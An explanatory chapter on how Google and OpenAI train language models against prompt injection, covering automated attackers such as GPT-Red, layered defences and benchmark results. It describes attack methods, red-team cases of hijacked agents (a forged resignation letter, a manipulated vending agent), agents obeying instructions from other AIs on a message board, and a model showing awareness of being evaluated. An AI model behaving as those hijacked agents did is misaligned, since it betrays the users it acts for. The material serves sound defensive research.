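Google trained Gemini, its family of language models, on prompt injections that an automated search had found. This method is closer to adversarial training for image models than StruQ or Meta-SecAlign are, because their attacks were written in advance. Gemini reads people's email and documents in Gmail, Docs and other Google Workspace apps, so anyone who can send a user a message can try to plant an instruction in it.

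Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described the work in a white paper in May 2025. Co-author Milad Nasr led the retest of 12 defences later that year, and another co-author, Christopher Choquette-Choo, later worked on OpenAI's GPT-Red.

### The email test

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an attacker tries to steal private data through an assistant that can read and send email. The user has already mentioned something private in the conversation, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private detail to the attacker, and fails if it only summarises the email.

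The attacker controls that one email and cannot see the conversation. The same text therefore has to work on many users with different secrets. For an injected text *a* and *N* test conversations, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the assistant leaks secret } s_i \text{ after reading } a \text{ in conversation } h_i\big]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the secret leaks and 0 if it does not, so an email that works in 300 of 500 conversations scores 60%. Eykholt and colleagues similarly looked for one sticker design that would work from many distances and angles.

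This is harder for the attacker than a test that allows a new injection for each scenario. But the test is narrow, because the user always asks for a summary and only a leak counts as harm. A good score is therefore no evidence that the assistant would resist an email telling it to delete files or misreport the email's contents.

Google automated the attacker with several kinds of search:

- In the actor-critic attack, one language model proposes injections and revises them according to how likely each is to make Gemini comply.
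- Beam search starts from a plain request for the data and adds random tokens, keeping those that make compliance more likely.
- Tree of attacks with pruning, adapted from a jailbreak method, also has a model rewrite the injection, but this attacker sees only Gemini's replies.

The first two need probabilities from inside the system, which outsiders normally can't see, so the third is a better guide to what a real attacker could do. Google still had reason to include the first two, because it wanted the attacks to be as strong as possible and considered weak ones uninformative.

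### Defences under static and adaptive attacks

Before turning to training, the researchers tried six defences that leave the model's weights alone. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a public summary of the white paper, sorts them into two groups. Three change the text that the model receives:

- In-context learning adds worked examples of attacks and correct responses to the prompt.
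- Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it from the user's request.
- Paraphrasing has a model reword the retrieved text, which may break an attack that depends on exact wording.

The other three check what goes in or comes out:

- A classifier looks for injections.
- Self-reflection asks the model to review its own behaviour.
- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable.

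These measures significantly reduced the success rate of static attacks. The researchers then let the automated attacker adapt to each defence, and even previously successful ones, such as Spotlighting and self-reflection, became much less effective.

The perplexity filter shows why a static result can mislead. The filter has a fair chance of catching the output of a beam search, because random tokens look improbable. An attacker who knows about the filter can switch to a method that produces fluent English, which gives the filter little to detect. Spotlighting has a different weakness. It marks the text the model should distrust but relies on the model to act on that, and a persuasive enough email can keep the model from doing so.

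Google DeepMind concluded that testing only against static attacks gives "a false sense of security", a phrase that also appears in the title of Athalye and colleagues' 2018 paper on image defences.

### What the fine-tuning taught the model

The fine-tuning moved the defence into the model. Google DeepMind calls this "model hardening", and it works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers assemble a large set of realistic scenarios in which the assistant handles sensitive information.
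2. The automated attacker finds injections that work in those scenarios.
3. Each training example pairs an attacked input with the response that a user would want, which carries out the original request and ignores the planted one.
4. Fine-tuning makes that response more likely.

In the email test, the right response is to summarize the email. A refusal would also protect the passport number, but training the model to refuse could cause over-refusal, which He and colleagues found in their small Llama model.

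The automated search takes the place of the inner maximum in the min-max objective. But Google DeepMind describes a large dataset, so the attacks seem to have been collected beforehand rather than found by a new search at every weight update. The SecPO experiments suggest that this difference may matter less than it once seemed to.

Google DeepMind reports that the training significantly lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting ordinary performance, and calls Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family up to that time. Its summary gives no percentages for either claim. The company also warns that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

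Adversarial fine-tuning plausibly reduces Gemini's ordinary ability only slightly. A robust image classifier gives up some useful evidence, but an assistant asked to summarise an email loses nothing by ignoring a command inside it. Robustness does conflict with usefulness when the user wants the assistant to act on a document, as with the landlord's notice that an early version of Meta-SecAlign failed to handle. A test made up only of summaries would not reveal that loss.

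The gain is harder for outsiders to judge because the same red-teaming system found weaknesses, supplied attacks for training and tested the result. The training may have made Gemini resistant mainly to that system's attacks, as happened with some malware detectors. Google's attacker did adapt to the model under test, which is better evidence than testing against a fixed list of injections, but a test with an independent attacker would be more convincing.

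### Whether a more capable model is safer

The white paper also argues that a more capable model is not automatically a safer one. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that gets better at this may also get better at following an attacker's instructions. Capability could also help, because a model that understands the situation better is more likely to notice that an email's request for a passport number is inappropriate.

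Some evidence comes from *FrontierBreach*, an outside benchmark by the security company PromptArmor. It takes professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks based on methods PromptArmor found in its own threat research. The attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, and 50.0% of the time against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro were about equally vulnerable, at 49.5% and 51.4%.

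Attacks succeeded less often against Google's later models. The success rate was 22.4% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper model, 4.3% against the later Gemini 4 Argon, and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon, the last of the three to be released. These models differ in size and generation as well as in safety training, so the figures can't separate the effect of capability from that of hardening.

Hirundo, an AI safety company, changed the weights of a compact version of Google's open model Gemma 4 to make it resist prompt injection. Google DeepMind has published Hirundo's claim that the modified model resists these attacks better than models over 100 times its size. Hirundo is promoting its own work, and small models also have an advantage on such tests if they fail to carry out complicated attacks. Still, the claim is consistent with the Kimi result.

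These results therefore support the white paper's claim as worded. They don't establish the stronger claim that capability makes no difference, because none of them compares small and large models with the same robustness training.

### Layers around the model

A month after the white paper, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five measures for Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app that Google used in addition to the training.

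Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions. Gemini answers using only the material they don't flag, and gives no answer if they flag all of it. Google trained the classifiers partly on attacks that outside researchers had reported through its reward programme. It was still rolling out the classifiers when it described them.

A second measure surrounds the retrieved content with reminders that the model should stick to the user's task. This changes the prompt, as did some of the defences that adaptive attacks had weakened, so it probably helps little against a skilled attacker.

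The third measure filters images and links in Gemini's answers. An image can leak data without a click, because displaying it makes the user's software request an address that may contain the stolen information. Gemini does not display images from external addresses, which prevents this kind of leak even if the model follows an injected instruction. For links, Google uses Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious addresses with a notice. This protection is weaker because a new address may not look suspicious yet.

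Gemini also asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. This can stop an attack that got past every other layer, if the user reads the request. Finally, Google notifies users when it has blocked an attack and links to an explanation.

Like Microsoft's monotonic malware models, the image rule guarantees protection against only one kind of attack. An assistant that can send email, for instance, could still leak data by email.

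For the layers that can make mistakes, the combined benefit depends on how the attacker behaves. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of injections and the hardened model obeys 10% of those it sees. If the failures are independent,

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

so only 1% of attacks succeed. But an attacker who can test against the whole system will search for text that beats both. If that raises the classifier's miss rate to 90%, about what Nasr and colleagues found for most injection scanners, the same calculation gives 9%, and the classifier has barely helped.

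Filters can also cause over-refusal, however well the model itself is trained. In one of Google's examples, a user asks for a summary of a file and gets a security warning instead. That is the right outcome if the file is malicious, but if the file is harmless, the filter has blocked a legitimate request. Google did not give the filters' error rates.

### Continuous hardening in Workspace

By April 2026 Google was treating prompt injection as an ongoing problem. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from, and describes how the company uses each new attack to update its defences.

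New attacks come from Google's human testers, its automated attacker, outside researchers paid through the reward programme, and public reports. Google also lets the outside researchers attack unreleased features at live hacking events. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is already known, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team.

A system called Simula then generates variants of the attack. Gavish reports that the new workflow increased the generation of synthetic data by 75%, which is a measure of output and not of security. Google uses the variants to update several defences, at different speeds:

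| Defence | How Google updates it |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules on links, tool use and user confirmation | Changes settings in a central policy engine, which is the quickest fix |
| Injection classifiers | Retrains them on some of the variants and validates them on others |
| Checks that use a language model | Rewrites the instructions given to that model |
| Gemini itself | Trains it further to ignore planted instructions |

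The fast fixes can block a particular attack until the slower retraining is done. They can be as crude as a rule that matches a pattern in the text, which an attacker may get around by rewording the injection. Retraining on variants of the attack is meant to cover the rewordings too.

Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini is much like Facebook's 2019 cycle of attacks and retraining, but Google has added automated attackers and synthetic variants. Gemini can also take actions as well as classify text.

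Google tests an update by simulating attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs, with the defence switched on and then off. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they can't switch off parts of Google's system. Gavish gives no figures from these tests, reporting only that hardening has reduced successful attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work.

The test attacks also come from the synthetic data. Keeping training and validation examples separate prevents a classifier from scoring well by memorising the answers, but both sets are based on the same catalogue of known attacks. Good scores would show that Google had covered those attacks and close variants of them. Red teams and outside researchers are left to find attacks outside the catalogue, and their success rates against the updated system would be more informative.

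### What Google has published about Gemini 4

Google announced the next generation of Gemini on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the first model as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence, all of which can involve reading material that an attacker may have altered. Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model for long tasks and cybersecurity.

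According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026), Google said at launch that Argon led a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from the AI security company Gray Swan, with an attack success rate of 0.7% across 15 adaptive attempts. This is Google's main figure on prompt injection, but the account is second-hand, and Future AGI sells security software for language models.

The figure can mean two quite different things. If attackers succeeded in 0.7% of scenarios when they had 15 attempts at each, Argon was very hard to fool. If 0.7% of individual attempts succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 of them would succeed in

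$$1-(1-0.007)^{15}\approx 10\%$$

of scenarios. The first reading fits the wording better. Even then, a real attacker can make far more than 15 attempts, and the Berkeley searches of 2026 used up to 800.

Future AGI mentions both adversarial training and real-time security checks as improvements in Argon, but does not separate their effects. It describes three runtime safeguards: smaller models that screen requests and the surrounding conversation, probes that read the model's internal activity for signs of dangerous knowledge, and a monitor that can stop the model partway through a task. Google built these against users who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the example of a jailbreak in which someone disguises a dangerous request as a harmless story, but a safeguard that looks for dangerous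 knowledge may not detect an instruction in an email to forward a contract.

The chapter on adversarial robustness in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also about jailbreaks. It covers how Google rates a jailbreak's severity, then gives results for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. The section on safety measures in the model's training takes up only about one of the report's more than 90 pages.

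Google did not run FrontierBreach, so the results are useful outside evidence that Gemini 4 is hard to attack, but they have limits. The margins of error are 2.9 percentage points for Argon and 2.2 for Carbon, so the benchmark can't establish which is more robust. PromptArmor also generated its test cases from known methods, so the benchmark is closer to a static test than to a search for attacks against each model. The company claims that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Carbon. If so, the existing tests have become too easy to measure further progress, and a score of zero on them would be weak evidence of robustness.

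Google appears to have published less about how it trained Gemini 4 to resist injections than it did for Gemini 2.5. It explained where the training attacks for the earlier models came from, what response it taught, and which other defences it had tried first. It seems to have published no comparable account for Argon or Carbon, and no comparison of either model with and without adversarial training. The low success rates could be due as much to the checks around the model, or to better general training, as to the method Google described in 2025.

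## OpenAI's automated attacker and the GPT models

Google hardened Gemini with attacks that automated searches had found. OpenAI also trained the attacker, a language model called GPT-Red that learned to write prompt injections by practising on other models. The company announced it in July 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra.

### A rule about whom to obey

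To make a model resist injections, a developer first has to decide how it should respond to them. Eric Wallace and five colleagues at OpenAI proposed a general answer in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the parts of a conversation from highest to lowest as the system message, the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results, such as emails and web pages. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. This rule covers both kinds of injection, so the model shouldn't let a customer override the shop's developer or an email override the person who asked for a summary of it.

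A model trained on the rule may still break it under attack. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, to follow the hierarchy. He and colleagues attacked it with two adaptive searches of about 250 attempts per task. The first search succeeded in 20 of 40 tasks and the second in 37. After further adversarial training, the first succeeded in two and the second in four. The hierarchy training clearly had not been enough to protect this model, though a small open model may be easier to fool than the ones behind ChatGPT.

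*IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset from OpenAI, turns the rule into exercises for an attacker and a defender. In each exercise, a high-ranking message contains an instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN. The attacker writes a lower-ranking message that tries to make the defender break that instruction, and a short program checks the defender's answer.

Such checks take little compute, but they can be too literal. In one exercise the defender had to avoid emojis and other symbols, and the checking program also counted Chinese characters as violations, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues describe tricks of this kind as common, so some of the "successful attacks" in this line of work exploit flaws in the checking program more than weaknesses in the model.

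Eight of the first ten names on *IH-Challenge* also worked on GPT-Red. It is harder to establish how many of them came from university research on robustness, because the GPT-Red paper gives only OpenAI as the affiliation for its 18 authors. One clear case is Sam Toyer, who had led *Tensor Trust* (2024), a largely academic project that collected prompt injections through an online game. Milad Nasr and Christopher Choquette-Choo had already worked in industry, on Gemini.

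### Hardening the Atlas browser

By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker to protect ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode in which the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker was trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections for this agent. The attacker could test a draft in a simulator, which returned the agent's likely actions and reasoning, and then improve the draft before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, and OpenAI hoped that access to it would help the company find attacks before they did.

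In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Other attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had appeared in neither OpenAI's human testing nor outside reports.

OpenAI adversarially trained the agent on attacks that still worked against it and released the new version to all Atlas users. The size of the gain is unknown because OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update. The update also strengthened the safeguards around the model, so it would have been hard to attribute any drop in successful attacks to the training alone.

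OpenAI did not claim to have solved prompt injection. It compared the attacks to scams, expected attackers to keep adapting, and advised users to browse while logged out when possible.

### One round of self-play

GPT-Red trained at the same time as its opponents, an arrangement known as self-play. A round goes like this:

1. The program picks a task that a model might do for a user, such as researching something on the web. It sets up the conversation and the files, and chooses one of several defender models.
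2. It chooses where the attack will go, typically in one tool result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually also sees the user's latest message.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender reacted, revises the draft and tries again, until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The program discards these trials and keeps only the final attack.
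4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. An invalid attack earns GPT-Red nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue the task from that point.
6. GPT-Red's reward depends on whether the attack achieved its goal. The defender's depends on whether it resisted the attack and finished the user's task.
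7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models' weights, making the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

Wallace and colleagues describe the rewards in words, and they vary between tasks. A simple version for indirect injection would be

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=V A,\qquad r_{\text{defender}}=T\,(1-A)$$

where *V* is 1 if the attack is valid, *A* is 1 if it achieves its goal, *T* is 1 if the defender finishes the user's task, and each is otherwise 0. If the defender notices the attack and abandons the task, both models get nothing.

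In the min-max objective, by contrast, the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss. Removing that symmetry prevents the defender from taking the easiest route to safety, which is to stop working whenever something looks suspicious. Jailbreaks need a different reward because refusing can be the right response. A grader measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to elicit an answer close to it, while the defender tries to avoid giving one.

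The trials in the third step make the attacker much more effective. In an experiment on *IH-Challenge*, an attacker that could revise its drafts based on the defender's reactions succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

OpenAI also used *IH-Challenge* to test whether self-play produces better defenders. It trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against each of three attackers: an untrained, prompted one, the same one able to try out drafts, and one that trained alongside the defender. The model facing the trained attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. Companies rarely publish comparisons this well controlled, but this one covered only direct injections and did not use a production model.

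During that training, the attack success rate rose each time the attacker found a strategy that worked, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker started with blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. Its later attacks were more elaborate and included text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. Another research group, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, independently discovered the imitation attack at about the same time, which suggests that determined outsiders could find it too.

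### Why GPT-Red needed many opponents

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few similar attacks and stopped exploring, a problem researchers call mode collapse. An attacker that has found one reliable attack gains little reward by looking for another, but a defender trained on thousands of versions of that attack learns to resist only that attack.

If a trick works 90% of the time against one defender, an attacker that faces only that defender is already close to the maximum reward. If it instead faces ten defenders and the trick works at the same rate on only two of them, it averages 18%, and it can gain most of the remaining reward by finding tricks that fool the other eight. OpenAI therefore included many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack.

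To check the effect, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Some attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had adapted to individual opponents. This is decent evidence of variety, though attacks that rely on the same trick can also fail to transfer because of their wording.

The full training run started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented. Most of its tasks were adapted from ordinary training exercises in browsing, email, programming and other work by adding a place for an attack. In some tasks, GPT-Red had to hide its instructions in pictures, such as a receipt or a web advertisement. Reusing ordinary exercises saves effort and lets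 the defender practise resisting attacks in the kind of work it will do for users.

### What GPT-Red could break

GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model. OpenAI also tested it on scenarios that were not in its training, taken from a public prompt injection contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. In a blog post announcing the system, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

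In the 2025 retest of 12 defences, by contrast, people did better than the automated search. But the retest pooled the efforts of all its human participants, while OpenAI's 13% appears to be an average. GPT-Red could also try its drafts on the defender before submitting one. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants without that ability and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

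A more realistic trial took place in OpenAI's office, where Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs, ran a vending machine. Vendy set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent by posing as an administrator. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards by the time of the announcement.

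OpenAI also had GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 not trained to attack try to steal data from a programming agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents outside researchers from using it to test other companies' defences or check OpenAI's results.

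### How its attacks entered GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red finished training, it generated prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, which also included ordinary tasks and other safety exercises. GPT-Red therefore did not improve while GPT-5.6 trained against its attacks. The SecPO experiments with stored attacks suggest that this may matter little if the attacks are strong and varied enough.

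OpenAI had already trained earlier GPT models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The first was GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's blog post, but GPT-5.2 according to its paper. GPT-5.1 came before the change in both accounts, so it is the best available baseline. OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy, but not on attacks from strong automated attackers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reports its safety tests of the model, describes three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The results depend heavily on the kind of test:

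| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in settings left out of training | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol |
| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% of the time (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Difficult attacks, datasets and a whole field of work left out of training | Mainly GPT-Red | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the time |
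| Replica of the public contest | GPT-Red, attacking each model anew | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from the same contest, replayed | Human contestants | None succeeded |

The lowest success rate, one in 2,000 for GPT-Red's direct injections, has attracted the most attention, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. On the difficult sets, between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI deliberately made part of that test hard by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. It also left one dataset from each field of work and all the advanced programming tasks out of the training. Some of the recorded failures are probably marking errors, because the tests contain wrong labels and ambiguous cases. The results on the difficult sets therefore overstate the everyday risk, but they are the best guide to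 how far the training carries over to attacks unlike those it used.

The fake-reasoning result is the most impressive in the table, but also the narrowest. GPT-5.1 failed almost every time, and GPT-5.6 almost never did. OpenAI had discovered this weakness with an early version of GPT-Red and trained against it for several model generations, so the result shows that adversarial training can almost completely fix a known weakness in a product, which is still useful.

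The replayed contest attacks are a static test, because people wrote them for older models and have had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports more exact figures for indirect injection, with average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are rates per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 15 against Sol would succeed at least once in

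$$1-(1-0.0377)^{15}\approx 44\%$$

of cases. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and the true figure is probably lower. The calculation still gives a better sense of the risk than 3.77% does. The cheaper models did slightly better than Sol, so the company's most capable version was not its safest, though the differences are small.

Models scored much better on an older test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, lists a perfect score for the new Sol on a set of known injections in connected services such as email. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick everyday answers, also has a perfect score, although GPT-Red reliably broke models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since dropped the test because recent models all do so well on it.

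### The limits OpenAI gives

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red was trained less on images, attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks than on single text injections. Consistent with this, the August models' jailbreak results were about the same as those of recent predecessors, though OpenAI was still changing the test and called the results "directional rather than definitive".

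In the replica of the public contest, GPT-Red attacked the model without the monitoring and filters that a product would have, so the success rate is higher than a real attacker could expect.

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-Red and related attackers, a weakness that receives less attention. Of the six sets of direct injections on which OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, five came from its own automated attackers and one from *Tensor Trust*. Google's evidence for Gemini 2.5 had the same problem, but OpenAI did more than Google to get around it by leaving out whole datasets and replaying human attacks.

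OpenAI reports in its blog post that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it also tested the model for refusals of legitimate tasks, but it gives no figures for either. The claim about abilities is plausible because the defenders in self-play earned their reward only by finishing the task. However, He and colleagues measured losses in small models, so figures would be useful.

### Whether a stronger attacker trains a stronger defender

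OpenAI expects better attackers to produce more robust models, which will in turn force attackers to improve. In November 2026, He and colleagues published a test of one part of that idea. They used RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published methods for training an attacker by reinforcement learning, to each attack the same small model on 560 tasks. They then trained the model on the attacks that had worked, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning.

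For the final test, they used 40 different tasks and three kinds of attack that they had not used in training. The last two columns below show the success rate of whichever attack did best. PIPETTE is the researchers' own method.

| Model and attacker | Training tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Vulnerable after reinforcement learning | Vulnerable after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
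| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more training tasks than RL-Hammer on both models, but in three of the four comparisons, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was more vulnerable than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many tasks, but reinforcement learning on its attacks left the model vulnerable in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for RL-Hammer's attacks.

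That gap is eight tasks out of 40. The other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a higher success rate does not guarantee a better defender, but only weak evidence that it does harm. PIPETTE had the highest success rate and also produced the best defenders.

He and colleagues blame mode collapse. Both older methods include a reward for variety, but it measures differences in wording, and an attacker can earn it by rephrasing the same trick. To measure variety of strategy instead, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected its victim, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each description into a list of numbers and looked for a small set of basic strategies that could account for them all:

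$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

The columns of *X* are the descriptions, the columns of *D* are the basic strategies, and Γ contains the weight of each strategy in each description. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the descriptions from the strategies. The second, weighted by α, favours using only a few strategies for each description.

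A language model then grades, from 0 to 1, how well the known strategies explain a new attack. The researchers applied this to attacks from outside the training. The score for the strategies RL-Hammer had found on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, however long RL-Hammer ran. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after an early point, even as it found more successful attacks.

PIPETTE turns the same score, *E*, into an extra reward for the attacker:

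$$r_{\text{coverage}}=A\,(1-E)$$

As before, *A* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack earns 0.1 if known strategies explain almost all of it (*E* = 0.9), and 0.8 if it relies mostly on something new (*E* = 0.2). The program rebuilds its list of strategies at intervals, so a new trick soon earns little reward. With this reward, the score on outside attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. Better coverage probably explains much of PIPETTE's advantage, although it also collected more attacks than the others.

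For the defender, PIPETTE adds a reward for each token. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so the program can ask how likely the model would have been to write the same token if someone had told it to ignore that text, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\ \text{told to ignore})}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\ \text{told to obey})}$$

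A token with a 40% probability in the first case and 4% in the second scores about +2.3, and training makes it more likely. SecOPD also scores tokens, but its teacher gets a version of the input without the injection. PIPETTE's comparison includes the injection, so the model can learn to recognise it and still use the text around it.

On Qwen3.6-27B, the two adaptive searches succeeded in 2.5% and 5.0% of tasks with PIPETTE, about one-sixth as often as with SecOPD. The model completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93.8% before the training and 84.5% with SecOPD. Under attack, it finished the user's task in about nine cases out of ten, while the undefended model finished nearly all.

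The study did not test GPT-Red directly. Each of its attackers trained against one small model that never changed, which is close to the arrangement OpenAI had rejected. When OpenAI trained an attacker without updating the defender, that attacker also became more repetitive and did worse against unfamiliar models. Both groups found the same problem, but OpenAI relies on a variety of opponents to address it, while He and colleagues reward new strategies directly. OpenAI has not published a measure of how many distinct strategies GPT-Red uses, and its success rates alone don't show whether it has avoided the problem.

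### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach for the new model. On OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections. In Gray Swan's external test, attacks had an estimated success rate over 15 attempts of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

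Adversarial training may not be the only reason for the gain. Astra also learned to identify injections as part of its general training in how to behave, and OpenAI made many other changes between the two models. The 99.99% result leaves almost no room for improvement on this test, so OpenAI will need a stronger attacker to measure further progress.

Resistance to jailbreaks, the weak point of the previous round, also improved. In an account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, which was a sensible precaution.

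The most revealing result is in the card's alignment section. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in which they could find a message board apparently used by other AI agents. The board contained instructions to do things the user had not asked for, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

OpenAI treats this as a test of how agents communicate, but planting instructions in content the model reads is very close to indirect prompt injection. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate ordinary risk. It is still a striking failure for a model that resisted about 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.6 had learned to distrust text that looks like an attack, and messages from apparent colleagues did not.

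GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models released later in September, did not quite match Astra. Sol followed the message board's instructions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and Luna followed them in none. OpenAI reports substantial improvements in both models' resistance to injections, but warns that some of Luna's jailbreak scores may reflect a tendency to refuse too many requests, including legitimate ones.

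OpenAI updated both models in October. Sol then resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the tests are comparable, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra on indirect injections and was only slightly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many users would therefore get much less protection than Astra's figures suggest.

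OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, covering new versions of Astra and Sol. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, which makes such tests harder to interpret.

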